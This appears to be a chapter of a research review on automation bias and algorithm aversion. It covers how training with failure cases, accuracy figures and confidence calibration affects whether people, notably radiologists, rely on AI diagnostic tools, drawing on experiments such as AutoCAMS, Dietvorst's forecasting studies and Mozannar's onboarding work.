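In an experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues found that people who checked everything could still miss errors, even in a simulator where the readings always gave the right answer. Fourteen students worked by hand throughout, and the other 42 used one of three versions of a diagnostic aid. One version only gave a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated one also carried out the actions once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis. All 42 had been told that the aid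 was not perfect and that they should check it, but it had never failed during their practice.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one, and 18 of the 42 people using the aid followed it. Of the 14 students who worked by hand, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose. The number of people misled did not differ significantly among the three versions of the aid.

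Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 7 had skipped a necessary check, and the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. According to the log, students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who followed the diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

The 11 students might have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway. Or they might have looked at the readings without taking them in, as a driver can look at a road sign and be unable to say a moment later what was on it. To find out, the researchers stopped the simulation in the 88-student experiment as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. (The 2012 paper also includes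 this experiment, so the two publications do not provide independent confirmation of its results.)

Eleven of the 88 students followed the false diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, but it had been far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Among the 77 who rejected the false diagnosis, four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

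Manzey and colleagues therefore distinguish three ways people can make a commission error. They may skip the check, discount what it shows, or look at the information without taking it in. The evidence for the third is suggestive, but it comes from four people in one experiment and from viewing times in another. The students also answered the questions after accepting the diagnosis, so some may have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then misremembered it because the diagnosis implied that it was normal.

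If some people look at information without taking it in, a course that only teaches clinicians to check more often will not help with all their errors. A radiologist who has learned to recheck every scan the software has cleared might still expect the scan to be normal when looking again. Meeting a failure might also make people take in more of what they look at, but Reichenbach and colleagues do not break down the eleven errors by whether the student had met an earlier failure. Students who had met one made only two errors, too few for a breakdown to settle the question.

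Nearly all the students who worked by hand, with the same readings but no diagnosis on the screen, got the answer right. This suggests another remedy, in line with Pesapane's advice that radiologists form their own interpretation before they open the AI's output. The experiment did not test that advice directly, because these students never saw the aid's diagnosis and had practised working by hand for longer than the others.

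Students skipped more checks when checking took more effort. In the 56-student experiment, they completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. Checking the most complex faults also required students to intervene in the system and watch what happened, and those with the most automated aid were especially likely to skip these interventions. Showing people a failure in training can give them a reason to check without making the check easier.

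### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Dietrich Manzey took part in all the Berlin experiments and co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review which states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That claim seems surprising given his own results.

The experiments broadly support the review on instructions. All three experiments described in detail above that involved missed alarms or false diagnoses included an explicit warning to check the aid, yet many students still made errors. Among students who received only the warning, 80% overlooked the first missed alarm in the 2008 experiment, 43% followed the false diagnosis in the 56-student experiment, and 20.4% did so in the 88-student experiment. As in Skitka's study, no group used the aid without a warning, so the warning's effect is unknown.

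Exposure to failures reduced automation bias but did not prevent it, as some students who had met failures still made errors in both experiments. Two missed alarms in practice cut omission errors by about 60 percentage points when an alarm first failed after practice. One early false diagnosis cut commission errors from about one in five to one in twenty.

Manzey himself seems to accept that training can reduce the bias. The 2010 and 2012 papers both suggest that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure, and the 2012 paper recommends considering it when designing operator training. The looking-without-seeing errors also support the review's emphasis on attention, since someone who knows the aid can fail may still open the right reading without paying attention to it.

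### How far the results carry over to clinics

The operators in the Berlin experiments were engineering students, aged about 24 on average, who had learned the system a day or two earlier. Manzey and colleagues think the students resemble the people who might run such a system. They resemble radiologists much less, because an experienced radiologist has years of practice at reading images without the aid and has probably formed a view of the software from using it.

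Each student also met very few failures in the part of the session where researchers measured performance, and for commission errors there was only one yes-or-no result per person. The share who followed a false diagnosis varied widely between experiments on versions of the same simulator, from 12.5% of all participants in the 88-student experiment to 74% in the missed-alarm one. That range is wider than the effect of having met an earlier false diagnosis. The fault, the way the experimenters taught the system and the test that students had to pass may all affect this share, so the size of the training effect in AutoCAMS is a poor basis for predicting its size elsewhere.

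Another difference is that habits had only a few hours to develop in the laboratory, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge, whereas in real work they develop over months or years. Twenty correct diagnoses in a row is a long run in AutoCAMS, but a radiologist may see that many in a morning.

The experiments also do not report enough to distinguish better error detection from lower trust. They report how often people with and without experience of failures missed faults or accepted false diagnoses, but not how often each group rejected correct diagnoses. In the 56-student experiment, students who used the aid repaired nearly all correctly diagnosed faults at the first attempt, while students who worked by hand averaged 91% over the same period. People who have only had a warning therefore seem to reject very few correct diagnoses. If experiencing a failure had made people reject correct diagnoses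 and rely on their own, they could have lost some of the aid's advantage over working by hand.

That was probably not a serious problem in AutoCAMS, because an operator who doubts a correct diagnosis can open two to four readings and, for the most complex faults, try an intervention that settles the question. More doubt leads to more checking, which usually shows whether the diagnosis is right. With a chest X-ray, a radiologist who doubts the software's verdict can often look again at a faint shadow and still not know whether it is a tumour.

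## Psychology experiments on trust after an algorithm is seen to err

Psychologists who study forecasting have tested whether people who see an automated aid fail also reject its good advice, and their tests were more direct than the AutoCAMS experiments. Participants watched an algorithm make mistakes and then chose between the algorithm and a less accurate person.

### Betting against the better forecaster

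Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five such experiments with a total of 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read real past students' application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, and predicted each student's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same data.

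The experimenters randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned the true result after each. Another saw only the model's 15 predictions and the true results. A third made predictions and also saw the model's, and the last group skipped this stage. The next stage covered ten more students, and all participants could earn a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. They had to choose in advance whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten.

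Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing themselves. But those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had watched it alongside their own attempts.

In another experiment, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment. Two more used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The last column of the table, derived from the published test statistics, compares people who watched both forecasters with people who had not seen the model perform. It gives the correlation between having watched both and choosing the human, where 0 would mean that watching made no difference.

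| Task and choice | Participants | Model's average error | People's average error | Strength of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model or oneself | 361 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 0.38 |
| Students, model or a stranger | 354 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 0.23 |
| Airlines, model or oneself | 410 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | 0.12 |
| Airlines, larger repeat | 1,036 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 0.15 |

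The larger repeat is the best evidence that the effect is real. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it to rule out chance, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The effect was smaller in both airline experiments, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. This may be because people take some account of how much better an algorithm is, but these experiments also differed in other ways, such as having participants work online and bet on a single prediction.

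Across the five experiments, 741 people watched both forecasters, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even people who had seen the model do better chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform, though in the smaller airline experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

Confidence ratings explain part of this. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither forecaster and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. People did not become significantly less confident in themselves after seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's. Those who watched both forecasters were about equally confident in each. But across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

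Another possible reason is that the first bit of error matters most. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti suggest that people see a bigger difference between a perfect forecast and one off by two than between one off by 10 and one off by 12. If so, a model's small errors could reduce trust in it almost as much as large ones. But people judged human forecasters the same way, so this cannot explain why they were more forgiving of themselves.

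Self-confidence also affects whether people choose the model. In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants watched both forecasters, and some could earn the bonus with any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth. This easier target made those participants more confident in their own predictions but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often. Similarly, a radiologist who finds a case easy might overrule the software because she is confident in her own reading, whatever she thinks of the software.

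These experiments measured how much participants relied on the algorithm, not how well they detected its errors. Participants could not accept one prediction and reject another, and nobody taught them where the model tended to go wrong. The results suggest a possible side effect of failure-case training but do not show whether the training works.

### What weakens the effect

People do not necessarily start out averse to algorithms. Collins's *Algorithm aversion* discusses people's reluctance to hand decisions to machines, but it also cites six experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019) in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no general preference for human answers when people evaluated responses to economic questions.

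These findings are compatible with Dietvorst's. In his first experiment, people trusted the model more than themselves unless they had seen it perform. But clinicians may trust algorithms less to begin with. In Logg's experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on it less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

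Giving people some control also helps. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and they made better forecasts as a result. A radiologist who can overrule the software already has this control, so she may be less likely to abandon it than Dietvorst's participants, who had to accept all of the model's predictions or none.

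Explaining an automated aid's errors can restore trust in it, even when that trust is unwarranted. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make errors, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid was unreliable. A teacher who explains that software missed a tumour because the image cut off the bases of the lungs may reassure radiologists in the same way. If they did not then check later images for that problem, the explanation would have made them more trusting without making them better at finding errors.

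Dietvorst's participants thought they were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. He and his colleagues suggest that convincing people that models can learn might reduce the aversion. Telling clinicians this would be honest only if their hospital's software did improve, and many products could keep making the same mistake until the next update.

Repeated use with feedback may increase or reduce trust, depending on the task. Dietvorst's participants saw another error in nearly every round of feedback, because forecasts are almost always off by some amount. In AutoCAMS, where a diagnosis could be exactly right, trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses.

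In another series of experiments, people avoided an algorithm more after blatant mistakes, which even someone with little expertise would recognize, than after mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. They reacted in much the same way to a person who made a blatant mistake. This is a problem for teachers, who may be tempted to pick the most striking failures because they are memorable. Radiologists can probably reject an AI's mark on a nipple shadow without training, so a session built on such examples could greatly reduce their trust while teaching them little about the errors they would actually miss.

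### How a staged session can mislead a careful learner

Dietvorst's participants saw randomly chosen examples of the model's work. In a failure-case session, the teacher picks cases because the AI got them wrong, and this selection can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the cases shown.

Suppose a radiologist believes, correctly, that her software is right on 95% of films. Her belief carries the weight of 20 cases, as if she had seen the software get 19 right and one wrong. She then attends a session with ten more cases and treats them as a fair sample. Her new estimate is

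(19 + correct outputs in the session) / (20 + 10)

This is the standard Bayesian rule for updating a belief about a proportion when a beta distribution represents that belief. Her estimate falls to 27/30, or 90%, if the session contains two errors, and to 24/30, or 80%, if it contains five, even though the software is still right on 95% of films.

Whether this matters depends on how accurate she is without the software. If she thinks she is right on 85% of films, she should still prefer the software's answer when she estimates its accuracy at 90%, but prefer her own when she estimates it at 80%. If she ignored the software on 1,000 films in the second case, she would get 850 right instead of 950, assuming she had judged her own accuracy correctly. Many of Dietvorst's participants made the same choice, but they had seen good evidence that the model was better, whereas she reasoned correctly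 from a misleading sample.

Her estimate would also recover slowly. An estimate of 95% requires 19 correct outputs for each error, so after the session with five errors she would have to see 90 correct outputs in a row to return to that level.

One way the teacher can prevent this is to tell the clinician the software's real error rate and the number of cases behind it. Suppose she hears that the software was right on 950 of 1,000 representative films. If she counts each of those films as much as each case she sees herself, five errors in ten cases lower her estimate of its accuracy only from 95% to 955/1,010, or 94.6%. She might reasonably give the 1,000 films less weight if they came from another hospital with different patients or scanners.

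The other is to tell her that the teacher chose the cases for their errors. She then can't infer how often the software fails from the number of errors in the session, so her estimate should stay at 95%. She can still learn what the errors look like. A good session would include both, so that she knows how often to expect errors and doesn't count the examples as evidence against that figure.

This is how it should work in theory, but people may not reason this way. A direct test would give all participants the same failure cases, tell only half the participants the real error rate, and compare how often each group then rejected right and wrong outputs. No one seems to have run such a test yet. The experiment with radiologists described next offers a clue, but all its participants received accuracy figures before they used the AI, so it can't show what difference the figures made.

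### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI and the radiologists each gave a probability for every possible finding, and the radiologists also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel.

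The AI by itself was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They did take the predictions into account, since the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3% when they could see them. Giving them clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a finding was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

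To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information, using X-rays that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI. In simplified form, their model is

log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before seeing it

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of another ratio, the probability of the AI's prediction if the finding is present divided by the probability of that prediction if the finding is absent. An ideal reasoner would give both sources full weight, so b and d would both be 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

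Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance of a finding, and the AI provides evidence of ten to one against it. The correct probability is then about 6%. If she gives her own reading full weight but the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, she will arrive at 27%. The researchers estimated that radiologists typically regarded a false positive as half as bad as a false negative, so they should recommend follow-up when the probability is above one in three. At 27%, she would rightly not recommend it. If a course then lowered the weight she gives the AI to 0.1, she would arrive at 35% and recommend follow-up for a patient whose correct probability is still about 6%.

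The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. A faint shadow might make a radiologist suspect a finding and also lead the AI to give that finding a probability of 30%. If she treats the prediction as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight can't make worse decisions than they would without it. The double counting therefore explains why uncertain predictions did harm.

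General distrust would deprive these radiologists of some of the benefit they get when the AI is confident, though it might protect them from some of the double counting when the AI is uncertain. Since the AI made no difference to their average accuracy, radiologists who ignored it completely would do about as well overall as they do now. But they would give up any chance of doing better, and someone who combined the two sources of information optimally would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

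A failure-case session could easily make the loss worse. The most instructive errors often seem to be those the AI made confidently, such as marking a film as clear when it showed a cancer. Radiologists who learned from such cases to doubt confident predictions would lose trust in the outputs that had been helping them. They would benefit more from learning to give confident predictions more weight and to ask whether an uncertain one told them anything they had not already seen.

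The radiologists as a group followed the AI too little, but not because they thought it was bad. In the survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Before the experiment, they had seen figures on its performance, a comparison with other radiologists and its outputs for 50 example patients. Seeing the figures evidently did not lead them to weigh the AI correctly, though they might have given it even less weight otherwise.

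### When lower reliance is a harm

Seeing an algorithm err can make people's confidence in it more realistic. In Dietvorst's first experiment, people who had seen neither forecaster thought the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had watched both put it at 37%. The average bonus implies that the real figure was about 18%, so the lower estimate was closer. Those who had watched both expected to come that close only 32% of the time themselves, so on average they still thought the model was better, but they made the mistake of betting on themselves.

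A clinician is therefore right to rely less on an AI where her own judgment is better, but she does harm if she also overrules it where the AI's judgment is better. The AI's overall accuracy doesn't show which cases are which. Suppose it is right on 950 of 1,000 films, but on only 20 of the 40 where it has marked something near a nipple. The radiologist is right on 85% of those 40 films and 85% of the rest. If she uses her own judgment on the 40 and follows the AI on the rest, she will get 34 of the 40 right instead of 20, and the total will rise to 964. If she uses her own judgment on all 1,000, the total will fall to 850.

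How much clinicians already rely on the AI also matters. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, breast-screening readers missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them too, so they had good reason to rely less on the AI when it cleared a film. Agarwal's radiologists had good reason to rely more on an AI that was confident a finding was absent. Teaching both groups to doubt the AI when it finds nothing abnormal would probably help the breast-screening readers and harm Agarwal's radiologists.

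## User studies that teach where an AI fails, and whether the lesson reaches new kinds of failure

Some computer scientists have taught people an AI's failure patterns rather than teaching them to doubt it in general. A failure pattern is a describable group of cases on which the AI errs unusually often. People can then use their own judgment on those cases and follow the AI on the rest. The learners were mostly crowdworkers, and they did everyday tasks such as looking for traffic lights in photographs.

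### How to turn errors into lessons

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated most of the teaching procedure. In one task, people used object-detection software to help them decide whether a blurred photograph taken from a car showed a traffic light.

The researchers first ran the AI on cases with known answers to see where it made mistakes. They also recorded how 25 people performed with and without the AI, because a lesson is only useful where people would otherwise use the AI too much or too little.

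The second step is to group the cases. Software turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. An algorithm then looks for clusters where the same advice, either to use the AI or to ignore it, is usually right and would prevent errors. It rejects clusters that are too small or too large to be useful.

Third, a language model reads captions of 15 images from inside each group and 5 from outside, and describes what distinguishes the group. The algorithm then finds images outside the group that fit the description and images inside that don't, and the model uses them to revise the description. For one group, the first description mentioned highways at night in various kinds of weather. After a comparison with busy city streets, the model added that the highways were free of traffic.

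The fourth step is teaching. For each group, the learner judges an example with the AI's answer on the screen, then finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the group's description, the accuracy of people and of the AI on such cases, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, and more examples. She repeats the lessons she got wrong. Finally, she takes a test without feedback.

### Half the learners drew the right lesson

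In an earlier experiment, reported in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), the learners had to describe the groups themselves. The researchers recruited 150 crowdworkers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A leading AI system for this task had only a few small groups of errors, so the researchers simulated an AI with more obvious weaknesses. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and the simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

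Fifty of the participants practised on nine questions, each from a different topic. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting passages that marked the edge of the group, and a list of typical words. They then wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. In the test, they either answered each of 15 questions themselves or handed it to the AI without seeing its answer. A comparison group received no teaching but saw the AI's answer before deciding.

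Overall, the two groups scored almost the same on how closely their answers matched the correct ones (58.2% with teaching, 57.6% without). The taught group did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6% against 57.6%) but worse on questions they handed to the AI (50.7% against 57.8%). The AI would have scored 46.7% over the whole test, so people who handed it questions at random would have scored about 46.7% on those questions. The taught group's 50.7% is not reliably higher, which suggests that they had learned little about when the AI would be right.

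The rules they wrote help to explain this, as only 25 of the 50 participants identified the topics correctly. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. A typical mistake was to conclude that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. Participants with correct rules scored 62.8% overall, compared with 53.5% for the rest. This doesn't prove that the rules helped, since careful readers would probably write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

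Another 50 participants learned by a simpler method that highlighted influential words without the contrasting passages, and only 14 of them wrote correct rules. The methods also differed in other ways, but the contrasting passages plausibly explain the gap. If so, a lesson on nipple shadows should include real nodules near the nipple, just as the test should.

### Better results with images than with quiz questions

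In the 2023 study, learners received finished descriptions, so they no longer had to work out the pattern. The researchers tested the method on the traffic-light task and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam set covering 57 subjects. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answered the MMLU questions and explained each answer in one sentence.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
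| Accuracy of the AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy of people alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy of people with the AI, no teaching | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy of people with the AI, after teaching | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| How often people chose the AI's answer, no teaching | 16.5% | 40.0% |
| How often people chose the AI's answer, after teaching | 25.5% | 40.6% |

With about 50 people in each group, the gain of 5.4 percentage points on traffic lights was statistically significant. Everyone, including the untaught group, first read a card giving the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image, such as 62% on those with one to four traffic lights. The untaught group was therefore a demanding comparison, close to an information-only control and with far more information than a general warning would give.

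The gain must have come from people choosing better when to use the AI's answer, or from their getting better at spotting traffic lights in blurred images, which they had just practised with feedback. Lower trust can't explain it, because people used the AI's answer more often after the teaching. Using it more often can't explain the gain by itself either, because people and the AI were about equally accurate. To check whether practice was the cause, the researchers had another group practise with feedback but without descriptions, on examples that a different algorithm had picked. This group reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than with no teaching. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the task didn't fully explain the gain. But the two taught groups differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the descriptions may have added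 little.

On the exam questions, the teaching had no effect. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often showed its uncertainty, so people could already tell when it might be wrong. They also point to the wide gap in accuracy between people and the AI. People answered only about half of the questions correctly by themselves, so a person who rightly doubted the AI's answer often couldn't give a better one.

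Showing people a recommendation to use or ignore the AI as they answer does not seem to replace teaching them where it fails. Participants who got no teaching but saw such a recommendation next to each question scored 69.8%, lower than people with no recommendations, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They also took about six seconds longer per question.

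### Which failure patterns are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why the lessons failed on exam questions. One possibility was that the AI had no failure patterns worth teaching. They judged a group of cases by two measures:

coverage = wrong outputs in the group / all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs in the group / right outputs in the group

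Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and 20 of them fall in a group that also contains 40 correct outputs. The group's coverage is 20/100, or 0.20, and its error ratio is 20/40, or 0.5. People will avoid at most a fifth of the AI's errors if they stop using it for this group, and they will discard 40 correct outputs.

Whether ignoring the AI on this group of cases helps depends on how accurate people are without it. The AI is right on 40 of the 60 cases. A person who is right on 85% of them gets 51 right, 11 more than the AI, but someone who is right on half gets only 30, 10 fewer than the AI. In general, ignoring the AI helps only if the person's accuracy on the group is higher than the AI's, which is 1/(1 + error ratio), or two-thirds in this example.

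Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, but they accept that a lower ratio could matter in medicine. The threshold would have to be lower for a tool that is usually right. If chest X-ray software is wrong on 20 films of a certain kind and right on 180, the error ratio is 0.11. A radiologist who is right on 85% of these films would get 170 right by ignoring the software, 10 fewer than the software. She should look at such films more carefully instead of rejecting the output, and she can't tell from the failure pattern which 20 of the 200 are wrong.

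The researchers applied the two measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each required. GPT-3.5 had five groups worth teaching, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2%. Even learners who perfectly followed a course on GPT-4o would therefore avoid only about one in nine of its errors. Both models are now old, and sorting the problems another way might have revealed other groups. Still, if better models have fewer large groups of errors, teaching failure patterns will achieve less as models improve.

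However, GPT-3.5's error ratio was above 0.5 in all five mathematics subjects and two of the health subjects, so a lack of patterns does not explain the failure on exam questions.

A second possibility was that the descriptions were poor. The researchers tested how well several automated methods recovered known failure patterns, using a language model to score each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the 2023 study averaged at most 3.25 for any combination of AI and question set. A much simpler method, which gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, came close to 4 in several cases and exceeded it in one. For abstract algebra, the 2023 method referred vaguely to complex mathematical problem-solving, while the simpler one mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups. Learners can recognize a question about cyclic groups but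 may disagree about which problems are complex.

### Predicting errors without being able to correct them

A third possibility was that people had learned where the AI fails but could not use this to answer correctly. Stringham and colleagues therefore measured error predictability, which is how well a person can tell from a case whether the AI is likely to get it wrong. They used the exam questions and descriptions from the 2023 study. Before and after the teaching, 20 people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, without having to answer the questions themselves.

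Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). People without graduate training in computer science gained more (0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those with it (0.11). In an earlier experiment that Mozannar and colleagues cite, seven hand-picked examples also made crowdworkers better at detecting the failures of an AI that answered questions about pictures.

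Together with the 2023 result, this suggests that the teaching improved people's predictions of AI failure without making their answers more accurate. But the two results come from different people, since Stringham and colleagues did not measure accuracy with the AI. Their study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions before and after the teaching. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried crowdworkers, but trusted only two of the six to have understood the task.

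More importantly, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the teaching, so a person who had perfectly learned a misleading description would still have scored well. The study shows that people can learn and apply the descriptions they are taught, but not how often they would have predicted GPT-3.5's actual errors or whether poor descriptions caused the failure in 2023.

The distinction between predicting an error and correcting it is still useful in medicine, because a clinician who distrusts an output often has options other than guessing. A radiologist who recognizes that the software is unreliable on a particular X-ray can ask a colleague or recommend a CT scan. A trial that scored only the radiologist's own final reading would miss that benefit.

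### When people only learn to use the AI less

Other attempts to show people an AI's weaknesses have mainly reduced their use of it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes an experiment with 234 people, some of whom "debugged" an AI by critically examining its performance. The researchers hoped this would help people judge when to rely on the AI's advice, but people relied on it less, and no more appropriately. The researchers suspect that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses caused this.

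In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants watched an AI tool produce diagrams from written requests, while the experimenters controlled how often it failed. Participants could then pay to use the tool on further tasks and earned money if it succeeded. The more errors they had seen, the less they were willing to pay. This drop alone doesn't show whether they could tell which tasks the tool would fail at.

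The traffic-light study may have had a better result than the debugging experiment because some of its lessons were to use the AI more, and because each lesson included the accuracy of people and of the AI on that kind of image. Nobody has established which of these differences mattered, and the two studies also used different tasks.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

An AI's stated confidence can also help people find its errors if they learn what it means. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of moving coloured dots. An AI announced which colour had the most dots and its confidence, from 0 to 100%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants had only the AI's confidence to go by. Over 50 rounds, they had to learn how that confidence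 related to the AI's accuracy, which was 50% overall.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI. The standard version was usually right when its confidence was above 50%. That threshold was 75% for the overconfident version and 25% for the underconfident one. In the fourth version, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

People learned all four to some extent. With the standard version, the share of wrong outputs they rejected rose from 52% in the first ten rounds to 82% in the last ten, while the share of right outputs they rejected fell from 28% to 10%. Those rates correspond to an increase from about 0.6 to 2.2 in d', which measures how well people distinguished wrong outputs from right ones.

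The reversed version was harder. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants were still at or below 60% in the last 20 rounds. In the other three versions, fewer than 15% scored that low. People apparently find it easier to adjust for an overconfident AI than to stop assuming that higher confidence means an answer is more likely to be right.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model:

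log odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log odds of the AI's stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how much the AI's stated confidence affects her judgment. After each round, both change in proportion to her surprise. An average participant began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so she thought the AI had a 65% chance of being right when it was 50% confident and an 89% chance when it was 90% confident. A wrong answer at 90% confidence then lowered both b and w, but a wrong answer at 50% lowered only b, because the log odds of 50% are zero.

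On this model, a session with only confident errors would lower both numbers, and adding some confident, correct outputs would raise them again. People in the experiment always saw a mix of right and wrong outputs, which may be part of why they learned so well.

The experiment was much easier than clinical work in other ways. Someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, which no clinical tool is likely to allow. Participants also got feedback within seconds and couldn't see anything in the dots that might contradict the AI.

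### Failures that nobody taught

Mozannar and colleagues (2021) propose a theory of how people generalize from examples. When a new case is similar enough to one or more taught examples, people follow the lessons from those examples. Otherwise, they do what they would have done without the training. Simulated learners who followed this rule exactly improved from 91.0% to 96.3% on an image-sorting task after four examples. But the rule implies that training won't change how people handle a failure that resembles none of the examples.

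The experiment with Wikipedia passages included a small test of whether the lesson carried over to new topics. The nine practice questions covered all but two of the 11 topics. Participants scored 43.0% on the questions they handed to the AI from those two topics, compared with 51.4% on those from the topics they had practised. The difference was not statistically significant, because few test questions came from the missing topics.

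Even a much larger version of this test could not have shown much transfer. The researchers picked at random the topics on which the AI would fail, so its failure on one topic revealed nothing about another. People also couldn't see the AI's answer before choosing. They could have carried over only a general tendency to trust or distrust it. But real failures are often related, so experience with one may reveal something about others. A radiologist who learns that software missed a tumour because the image left out part of the lung might reasonably worry about other incomplete images.

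People can also apply a lesson where it doesn't belong. Stringham and colleagues included five questions that matched none of the descriptions. After the teaching, participants recognized in only 63% of these cases that no lesson applied. Their scores also fell in four subjects that the descriptions didn't mention. Accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, apparently because people applied a lesson that the AI was good at sociology, and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning, probably because they remembered that the AI was bad at mathematics. For clinicians, trusting the AI too much would be the more dangerous mistake, since a lesson about where it does well could make them less careful with cases that only look similar.

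General caution may carry over to new cases more easily than knowledge of particular failures. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images showed blasts, immature white blood cells that can be a sign of cancer. They trained with the correct answers, practised with an AI's predictions, then judged more images without the AI. For some participants, the AI was right 94% of the time but gave cautious probabilities. Their own estimates became less extreme, and their average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, but they did not improve more than the others at distinguishing blasts from other cells. The experiment taught people about uncertainty rather than the AI's failures, but a course based on failure cases could have a similar effect.

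This limited transfer is consistent with the AutoCAMS experiments, in which practice with missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. None of the user studies in this chapter tested clinicians, so they can't show whether medical knowledge would help. It might, because a radiologist who understands why the software failed on one image is more likely to recognize the same cause in another than a crowdworker who has only memorized a topic.

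### A different or updated model

Failure patterns differ between models. Someone who had learned GPT-3.5's five weak areas in school mathematics would distrust GPT-4o in several areas where it no longer made many errors. Stringham and colleagues give changes in AI models as one reason to automate the search for failure patterns, since a hospital could then repeat the search after each update. But the hospital would also have to retrain its staff, who would have to unlearn the old patterns.

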